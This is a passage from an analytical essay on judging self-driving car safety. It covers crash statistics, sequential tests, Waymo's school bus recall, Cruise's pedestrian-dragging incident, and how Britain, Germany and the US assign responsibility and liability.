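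Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. It does report 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected for human drivers, a difference of 55. Those figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58, so at most about 3 were fatal, not counting any for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

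At the IIHS human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. The chance of having none at that rate is 0.25%. The chance of having three or fewer is 15%, so a record of three would not be strong evidence of an improvement. Waymo's summary leaves out its number of fatal crashes, so readers can't tell from it whether the record already shows a lower fatal-crash rate.

The result for serious injuries is strong and makes fewer deaths likely, but the checklist warns against extrapolating from minor crashes to severe ones because their causes can differ. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash in which it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of those in which it replaced the driver responding to it. Such simulations help when deaths are too rare to compare statistically,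 but they cannot cover fatal errors that human drivers never make.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes more miles than showing that it is no worse. By the shortcut above, a fleet whose true rate is 20% lower than the human rate needs about 77 crashes before the interval excludes the human rate, and one whose rate is 50% lower needs about 8. The table converts these counts into miles, using the IIHS human rates.

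| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the fleet is 20% better | Miles needed if it is 50% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 24 million | 4 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 1.49 | 65 million | 11 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 4.4 billion | 0.7 billion |

These figures are rough, and a fleet that drove exactly this far would have only about an even chance of a clear result. It would need roughly twice as many miles for a four-in-five chance.

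### When old miles stop counting

All of this assumes that the fleet has one fixed crash rate, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools every version in its published results, arguing that recent versions dominate the data because mileage has grown quickly, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. Both points are fair, but pooling can hide a bad release. If a new version drove the latest 10% of the miles and crashed twice as often per mile as the old version, the pooled rate would rise by only 10%.

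Improvements are also hard to confirm. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but those rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so the difference could easily be chance. The fleet's mix of cities and streets also changed, which could have lowered the rate without any improvement in the software.

Judging by its published totals, Waymo drove at least 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If the whole fleet used a new software release that matched Waymo's earlier crash rate, it would have four or five police-reportable crashes a week, compared with about 14 at the human rate. A large increase in crashes would be visible within weeks. But even human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over the distance the fleet covers in three months, so Waymo may replace a release long before anyone can measure its fatal crash rate.

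New cities raise a similar problem, which insurers handle with credibility theory. They estimate a city's crash rate as

*Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate elsewhere)

The weight *Z* starts at 0 for a new city, whose estimate comes entirely from elsewhere, and rises towards 1 as the city builds up its own record. In his pricing study, Jang used 116 million miles of driving to calculate weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for Waymo's four cities, so each city's own record counted for less than half of its estimate. He also tried giving more weight to similar cities, based on things like road layout and pedestrian numbers, but calculated that the benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

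Moving to motorways is a bigger change than moving to another city, because traffic is faster and stopping in a lane is dangerous. Waymo leaves motorways out of its published comparison because it has too few motorway miles. Its record on city streets is some evidence that the company can build safe software, but it does not measure how that software drives at 65 mph. Snow would also be a big change, since none of the cities in the comparison gets much of it.

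### Deciding before all the miles are in

Waiting for a fixed mileage is wasteful if the answer is clear much earlier. But repeating an ordinary statistical test after every update, and stopping at the first good result, is misleading. If a fleet is no different from human drivers, a single test wrongly shows a difference 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one such error rises to about 19%.

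Sequential tests allow repeated checks by setting stricter limits in advance. The classic one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible crash rates. Let *r*₀ be the human rate, *r*₁ a lower rate that would count as a clear improvement, *m* the miles so far in millions and *n* the crashes so far. The running score is

(*r*₀ − *r*₁)*m* − *n* ln(*r*₀/*r*₁)

With a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles and a target of half that, every million miles adds 2.03 to the score and every crash subtracts 0.69. The test ends if the score reaches 2.94, when the data are 19 times as likely under the lower rate as under the human rate. It also ends if the score falls to −2.94, when the data are 19 times as likely under the human rate. Each kind of error then has a probability of about 5% or less.

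On the IIHS data, the score was about 1.0 at the end of 2022, after one crash in 0.85 million miles, which was not enough evidence to decide. By the end of 2023, with 17 crashes in 10 million miles, it was 8.5. The test would have favoured the lower rate after at most a fifth of the miles in the full study, unless a run of crashes early in 2023 had already ended it in favour of the higher rate. A fleet with exactly half the human crash rate needs about 4.3 million miles on average to pass this test, while a fixed test with the same error rates needs about 7.8 million.

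The saving is real only if somebody chooses the rates, the limits and the definition of a crash before seeing the results, because a company that could change the definition halfway through could pass almost any test. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues similarly recommend that companies publish their benchmarks in advance and justify the periods they report on.

A sequential test also requires many miles when the crashes it counts are rare. If the same test used fatal crashes and the IIHS human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 267 million miles without a fatal crash to pass, and each fatal crash would add about 63 million miles to that requirement.

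## When should a problem in the data stop a fleet?

Crash rates change slowly, and a serious new fault may first appear as a handful of incidents in which nobody is hurt. The company then has to decide whether to carry on, send out a fix, keep its cars away from certain places or take them all off the road. It usually has to do this before the statistics are clear, so it helps to agree beforehand which numbers should lead to which response.

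### Turning a safety claim into an alarm

Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, a company writes a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard leaves the company to define "safe" and then show that its car meets that definition.

A safety performance indicator connects a claim in the safety case to data, such as data from the road. It consists of a measurement and a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. The company then has to change the car, restrict where it drives or find a better argument. Ordinary performance figures, such as the average wait for a ride, can get worse without contradicting anything in the safety case.

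Here is an invented example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Measurement | Illegal passes per week, counted from the cars' recordings and from cameras on the buses |
| Threshold | Three passes in one week |
| Response | Stop service around school bus routes at school times until engineers find the cause |

Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses in a school week. If the cars only just meet the claim, they will pass an average of 0.5 buses a week. The Poisson formula gives a 1.4% chance of three or more passes in a week, so the company would restrict its service needlessly about once every 70 school weeks. If a software fault makes passes ten times as common, the average rises to 5 and the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off in the first week. With a threshold of four, a false alarm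 would come about once every 570 school weeks, but the chance of catching the fault in the first week would drop to 73%.

The company should still examine every pass, because one recording may be enough to reveal a fault. It also has to count passes separately for each software version, because a bad release on a small group of cars might go unnoticed in the fleet's total.

The measurement is the hardest part to get right. A car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't log an encounter with one, so the example also uses the buses' cameras. The same problem can arise when a remote worker wrongly tells a car that a bus's signals are off, as happened in Austin. If the company relied only on what its own system recorded at the time, it could miss the failures it most needs to find.

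### What Waymo checks before a release

Companies also use thresholds to decide whether new software is ready for the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's own account, names the "avoidance of unreasonable risk" as the central principle. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo makes this principle more concrete by identifying hazards and linking them, through indicators, to a set of acceptance criteria. The indicators cover matters such as avoiding incidents, completing trips and obeying traffic rules. Waymo also has to justify the criteria and check that the set is complete.

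Waymo approves a software release using metrics whose values are only predictions before deployment, so a release can pass every check and still perform worse than predicted. Once the software is on the road, Waymo compares its performance with those metrics.

Waymo publishes the kinds of criteria it uses but not the numerical thresholds. Outsiders don't know what predicted crash rate would block a release, how many traffic violations Waymo would tolerate, or how far a release may fall short of predictions before Waymo withdraws it. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it relaxed a threshold to release on time, though the numbers would mean little without the definitions and simulations behind them.

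Other companies face the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. It concludes that the fundamental challenge is determining when the evidence is sufficient, and that producing more evidence doesn't settle this.

A company can limit the damage from a bad release by installing it on a few cars first. This works well for common faults, but a short trial could easily miss a rare one. If a fault would cause five school bus passes a week across the whole fleet, it would cause only one every four weeks, on average, with the new software on 5% of the cars.

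### What companies have to report

In the United States, companies must report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

| Deadline | Which crashes |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys or, for an ADS, any vehicle needs a tow |
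| The 15th of the following month | Other ADS crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and cheaper ones if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Before the change, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and again within ten, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They no longer have to file a report in months when they have nothing to report, or repeat one that another company has already filed, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports criticised the agency for doing little about underreporting. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

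The longer deadline probably makes little difference to investigations that take months, though four days could matter if a fault is likely to injure someone else that week. A bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. It doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance. NHTSA can investigate such incidents but must learn about them another way.

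UN Regulation 185, which governments adopted in June but which is not yet in force, would go further. It would require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report "critical and significant occurrences", and the cars would have to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving. The term "occurrence" could be interpreted broadly. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists a repair that ignores the manufacturer's instructions as an example of a maintenance issue, and a companion proposal covers any identified cyber threat to a safety-relevant control unit. Manufacturers might therefore have to report a problem before it causes a crash. Governments expect to vote on the guidance in March.

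A manufacturer can also report an occurrence without knowing how to stop its fleet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed on 2 October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Ten months earlier, during the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of cars had needed help at once.

### The school bus recall

The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall arose from two pieces of software working together. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are programmed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including buses. This feature had not caused the fault before a release dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could register as blocking its path and drive on to clear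 the way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
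| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA began with a single media report. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. A local television station had broadcast video of the incident, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the agency thought it very likely there had been other cases.

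Waymo's own monitoring had also picked up a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and its engineers investigated and found the cause in October. Still, it took 56 days from the first known case to finish rolling out the fix. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo has linked to the fault. The recall was then mostly a formality for the cars themselves, since they all had the fix already.

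Waymo could also have restricted its service. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, when NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

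Waymo told KSAT that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board had also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figure for either the cars or the people. The claim is plausible. In the 12 January incident, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and the NTSB found that five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

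### Did the remedy work?

Early counts of incidents after the fix differ. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported 20 incidents in Austin by 5 December, one of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and six in Atlanta. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported at least five violations in Austin after an update meant to fix the problem. The difference may come from the twelve-day rollout, since some cars could have passed buses after Waymo announced a fix but before they received it. By late January the Austin count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

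According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The agency's main reason for the query is that most of the reported incidents happened after the rollout ended.

This is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the fix was useless. The first period, from the first known case to the end of the rollout, lasted about eight weeks, and the second, from the rollout to the query, lasted nearly a year. If the cars had passed 20 buses in the first period and 30 in the second (invented numbers), 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to about 0.6. To judge the fix properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

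It also needs to know why each car passed. The fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way, but it could not prevent mistakes by remote workers. NHTSA is therefore looking at what caused the later incidents as well as whether the remedy was adequate. A company that checks only whether one bug is gone may miss another cause of the same dangerous behaviour. An indicator that counts every illegal pass, whatever the cause, would catch both software faults and remote workers' mistakes.

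Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and an incident leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much worse failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

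Philip Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces a series of mistakes by the software:

- It did not recognise that the other vehicle was about to hit the pedestrian.
- After that first impact, it lost track of her.
- When it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that it had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian.
- It did not detect that it was dragging her, although one of its cameras could see part of her legs.

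The software had also misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic when it should have kept the car still because a person was underneath. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, as Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He suggests that the company could have avoided the dragging if the car, after hitting a pedestrian, had waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. That check would have been worth a few minutes of blocked traffic.

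Cruise's handling of the information made things worse. The contractors who provided remote assistance apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it first saw ended before the car pulled over, while Cruise maintained it had shown the full recording. An external investigation commissioned by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other failings.

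On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere.

A crash rate would have been a poor way to detect this fault. Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about 40 to 400 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so one more would hardly change the total. The dragging alone showed that the software needed a different rule for what to do after hitting someone.

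### Can a good average excuse a repeated failure?

Waymo also pointed to its safety record when it announced the school bus recall, NPR reported. If its cars are safer than human drivers, taking them off the road puts people at greater risk, because they will make many of the same trips in cars with human drivers.

A rough estimate suggests that grounding Waymo's fleet would have led to more injuries. The IIHS figures imply that its cars have about one fewer injury crash per million miles than human drivers would. If Waymo had grounded the fleet for the eight weeks it took to fix the school bus fault, and human drivers had covered all 16 million miles, there would have been about 16 more injury crashes. By comparison, the two school districts knew of about 25 illegal passes, none of which led to a collision. Some of the replacement drivers would also have passed school buses illegally.

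The estimate is probably too high, because some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and a professional driver may be safer than the average one. Even if it is several times too high, grounding every car in every city looks like an overreaction. Kalra and Groves made a related argument about the harm of waiting for nearly perfect cars in a 2017 study, cited in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020).

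Waymo could also have stopped service only in places and at times where children were getting on and off buses. Suppose that Austin accounted for 5% of the fleet's miles and that 40% of those fell within the hours the school district named. Stopping service there during those hours would have removed about 320,000 miles over the eight weeks and resulted in about 0.3 more injury crashes. Preventing a dozen illegal passes would have made this worthwhile if each pass had more than about a 3% chance of injuring someone.

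Nobody knows whether the chance was that high. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision show only that it was probably below 12%. The threshold also depends on how bad an injury is. If hitting a child getting off a school bus is ten times as bad as a typical injury crash, the restriction would have been worthwhile at a chance of about 0.3%. On these numbers, there was a reasonable case for restricting service in Austin but hardly any case for grounding the fleet.

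Other objections to judging a fleet by its average safety don't depend on counting injuries. The children at the bus stop bear the risk of the fault but may get little of the benefit from safer taxi rides. A human driver with a spotless record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. And every car running the same software can repeat a mistake until someone fixes it, whereas one careless person's habits don't spread to thousands of other drivers.

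Standards and rules deal with this unevenly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that under UL 4600, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the vehicle's overall risk, not on each risk alone, so a low enough total could in principle make up for a particular weakness. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how developers working under the EU's approval rules and UN Regulation 157 should address anything beyond net accident statistics. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria for a fleet's overall record from "scenario-based" criteria for particular situations. A company that had to meet both could not use a good motorway record to make up for passing stopped school buses.

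That seems the right approach. A low crash rate is a strong reason not to ground a whole fleet, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault in place when a fix or a narrow restriction would deal with it. The size of the response should depend on how well the company can confine the problem. School buses run at predictable times, so Waymo could have planned around them. Cruise could not have scheduled around its problem, because a car can hit a pedestrian on any street at any hour. But it could have made its cars stay put after such a crash until a person had checked.

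A regulator can accept a narrow remedy like that only if it trusts the company to describe the problem accurately and report whether the remedy works. California's regulator no longer trusted Cruise to do so. A low crash rate could not have restored that trust, because the regulator would have had to calculate the rate from Cruise's own reports.

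## Who sets the threshold, and who answers if it is wrong?

Uber's engineers decided that their test car would wait one second before braking in an emergency. No public authority had approved that delay. The operator was supposed to intervene during it, but the car gave no alert. After the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator.

Being "responsible" for a self-driving car can mean choosing a threshold, approving it, having to act on it, or paying or facing punishment if it is wrong. The table shows roughly how three countries divide these roles for a driverless robotaxi, for example when the threshold is how heavy rain must be before the car pulls over.

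| Role | Britain, under the 2024 Act | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the threshold | The developer, under principles that a minister writes and Parliament approves | The developer, under duties set by statute | The developer |
| Approves it | The minister, by authorising the car | A federal authority for the car and a state authority for the area where it drives | No federal body in advance; some states, through permits |
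| Acts on it | The car and a licensed operator | The car and a "technical supervisor" | The car and the company's remote workers |
| Pays or faces punishment | The insurer pays victims; the developer and the operator face penalties | The car's keeper and the insurer pay victims; a negligent supervisor may also have to pay | The company, through lawsuits, recalls and lost permits |

### Britain: immunity with an end time

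Under the British Act, the authorised self-driving entity would answer for how the car drives, and a licensed operator would deal with problems on trips with nobody in charge on board. Both must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. If a car broke a traffic law, the minister could order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The minister could not do so if the violation was solely caused by the operator breaching its licensing requirements.

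In Britain, a self-driving entity might blame the operator for a mistake like the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. But the entity would probably struggle to show that the operator was wholly to blame, because its own software had acted on a single answer without checking it.

In a car that may hand over control, the person in the driving seat is the user-in-charge. They commit no offence through the way the car drives itself, but this immunity doesn't cover their own condition, so they could still commit an offence by being drunk. The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver for most other purposes.

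The immunity ends after a transition demand, though not immediately. Suppose the car gives its user ten seconds to take over.

| What happens | Is the user protected from prosecution for it? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds 6 seconds after the demand | Yes |
| The user takes over after 8 seconds and can't prevent a violation that the car has already set in motion | Yes, unless driving below the careful and competent standard also contributed |
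| The user does nothing, and the car commits a violation after 12 seconds | Generally no |
| The user does nothing, and the car breaks the rules on coping safely with an unresponsive user | Yes, for violations that result from this |

The demand must also meet the authorisation requirements, which are supposed to ensure that any legal user can perceive it. If a car gave a deaf user only an audible warning, that user could argue that their immunity had never ended.

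To use the immunity in court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that their time to take over had not run out. The best evidence would be the car's data, which the company may hold. The data-sharing provision in the UK Parliament's Act mentions public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but not a user facing prosecution.

Most of this is not yet in force. Ministers decide when most parts of the Act take effect, and they have brought other parts into force first.

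| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Offences of tampering with a car's software or fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, without the civil sanctions |
| Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles | From 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, operator licensing and the user's immunity | Not in force on 12 June 2026 |

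The exception for civil sanctions comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, and the marketing date comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Khastgir says in *Expert comment automated vehicles permits for automated passenger services regulations 2026* that permits bring regular reassessment instead of an indefinite licence. The law firm Lewis Silkin says that the minister can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and that the consultation on those principles ran until 9 September 2026.

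Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore does not have to prove that the software was defective.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre. The car's registered keeper has this role by default and can delegate it (Library of Congress, 2021). The supervisor is not a substitute driver and does not have to watch the car constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's slides, *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The car must alert the supervisor when it needs a decision.

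*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes who is liable under German law when a self-driving car causes damage. The car's keeper must pay even without being at fault, except in cases of force majeure, which do not normally include a failure of the car's automation. The law presumes that a human driver is at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. It makes no such presumption about a technical supervisor, who is liable only for breaching a duty negligently or intentionally.

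This is fairly generous to the supervisor, and victims can still be paid because they can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer and the manufacturer can argue about the software afterwards. The research service considers the biggest unsolved problems to be settling that argument and fitting the rules to new EU law on AI.

Kröger and Brettin found detailed rules on remote operators' qualifications but only vague descriptions of their duties. They also see limits to relying on a person to make the hardest decisions to compensate for a sophisticated system's shortcomings. German law usefully limits that person's power by requiring the car to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and seek a minimal risk condition instead.

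Germany gives the driver of a Level 3 car less time to take over than Britain would. The driver may look away from the road, but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, and also when they should have noticed that conditions no longer suit the system. The car records the time of the signal, which helps to show whether the driver was late or the system failed. Such cases will be rare for now, since Mercedes-Benz and BMW both announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

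### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without waiting for the government to test them. These standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but none specifies how well an ADS must drive. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while the United States has relied on manufacturers' voluntary safety reports for automated driving, as Kröger and Brettin note.

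NHTSA's main power is to order a recall once cars are on the road, if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer can fight the order in court, but manufacturers usually recall cars themselves before NHTSA orders it, as Waymo did over school buses. A company may therefore choose a threshold, use it in thousands of cars on the road and first discuss it with NHTSA after something has gone wrong. However, the recall power also lets NHTSA act against dangers that no existing standard covers.

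States control who may operate self-driving cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and a separate commission decides who may carry passengers. But until recently, the state's police had no good way to deal with ordinary traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. In Texas, where the law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, police could cite Waymo for passing school buses.

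Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit, a record that the company did not choose to create. One notice means little, but forty for the same manoeuvre would be hard for a company to explain away. The record will still be incomplete, because an officer has to see the violation.

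### Prosecuting the operator but not Uber

In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the Tempe crash announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but she published very little of her reasoning. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

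Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash and stopped testing for months. But no court decided whether it was criminal to switch off the car's original emergency braking, cut the crew from two people to one and build in the delay.

Either an attentive operator or Uber's later software would probably have saved the pedestrian. The crash therefore had at least two preventable causes, and the criminal case dealt with only one of them.

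This outcome has an ordinary legal explanation, but that doesn't make it a good division of blame. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it is much easier to show a jury a cabin video of someone looking down at a phone than to explain a series of engineering and staffing decisions by many people, none of whom may have understood the whole risk.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case ended differently for the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

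In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation figures are Tesla's share of a $129 million total.

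Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and that he overrode the car's control of its speed by pressing the accelerator. This is a serious argument, because a driver who does that has not left all of the driving to the car. The plaintiffs respond that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

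Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November, it again urged the court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict against Tesla punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber has a point about predictability, because a jury that finds a car's driver monitoring inadequate doesn't tell the next manufacturer how many seconds of inattention to allow. But if common practice in the industry were always a sufficient defence,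 companies could keep the standard low by all doing the same thing.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They presumably mean three times Tesla's own share, because three times the full $129 million in compensation would be more than the jury awarded. This limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million.

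An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that punitive damages give companies a reason to build safer products, as Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports. In economists' version of this argument, a company that pays for only one in five of the injuries it is liable for needs to pay five times the harm each time to have the right incentive. Tesla's bill is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be about right if companies paid for a little over one in six such injuries. Nobody knows the real proportion, and courts also use punitive damages simply to punish.

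### The moral crumple zone

What happened in Tempe may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on mistakes by operators and pilots who had been working with confusing automation.

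The Tempe case partly fits the metaphor, since Vasquez had the least say over the design and received the only criminal conviction. But she had more control than the metaphor suggests, because she could have looked at the road.

The usual reply to Elish is that supervisors accept a duty. Vasquez took a paid job whose main task was to watch the road, and McGee chose to use a system that requires constant attention. If accepting a duty did not oblige people to carry it out, no one could rely on a pilot, a lifeguard or a night nurse.

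I think this reply is right about the supervisor, but it doesn't settle whether the company is also at fault. A person can be guilty of neglecting a duty while the employer is guilty of designing a duty that people predictably neglect. Swimming pools rotate their lifeguards because attention fades, and a pool that left one on duty alone for ten hours could not defend itself by pointing to the lifeguard's signed contract. Uber likewise relied on a single operator whom it barely supervised. Accepting a duty also counts for less if the person didn't know what they were accepting, so the dispute over what McGee understood about Autopilot matters a lot.

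The Key Largo case counts against Elish's idea as a general prediction, because the company has so far fared worse than its share of the fault would suggest. The two cases probably differ more because of the kind of proceeding than because of the companies. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage and award damages for a design decision, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and the easiest defendant to identify is the person who was in the car.

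The British Act tries to avoid this by making it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold required information. If the offence hides a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and someone then dies in such an incident, an individual can be sentenced to up to 14 years in prison. Ministers can also require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information.

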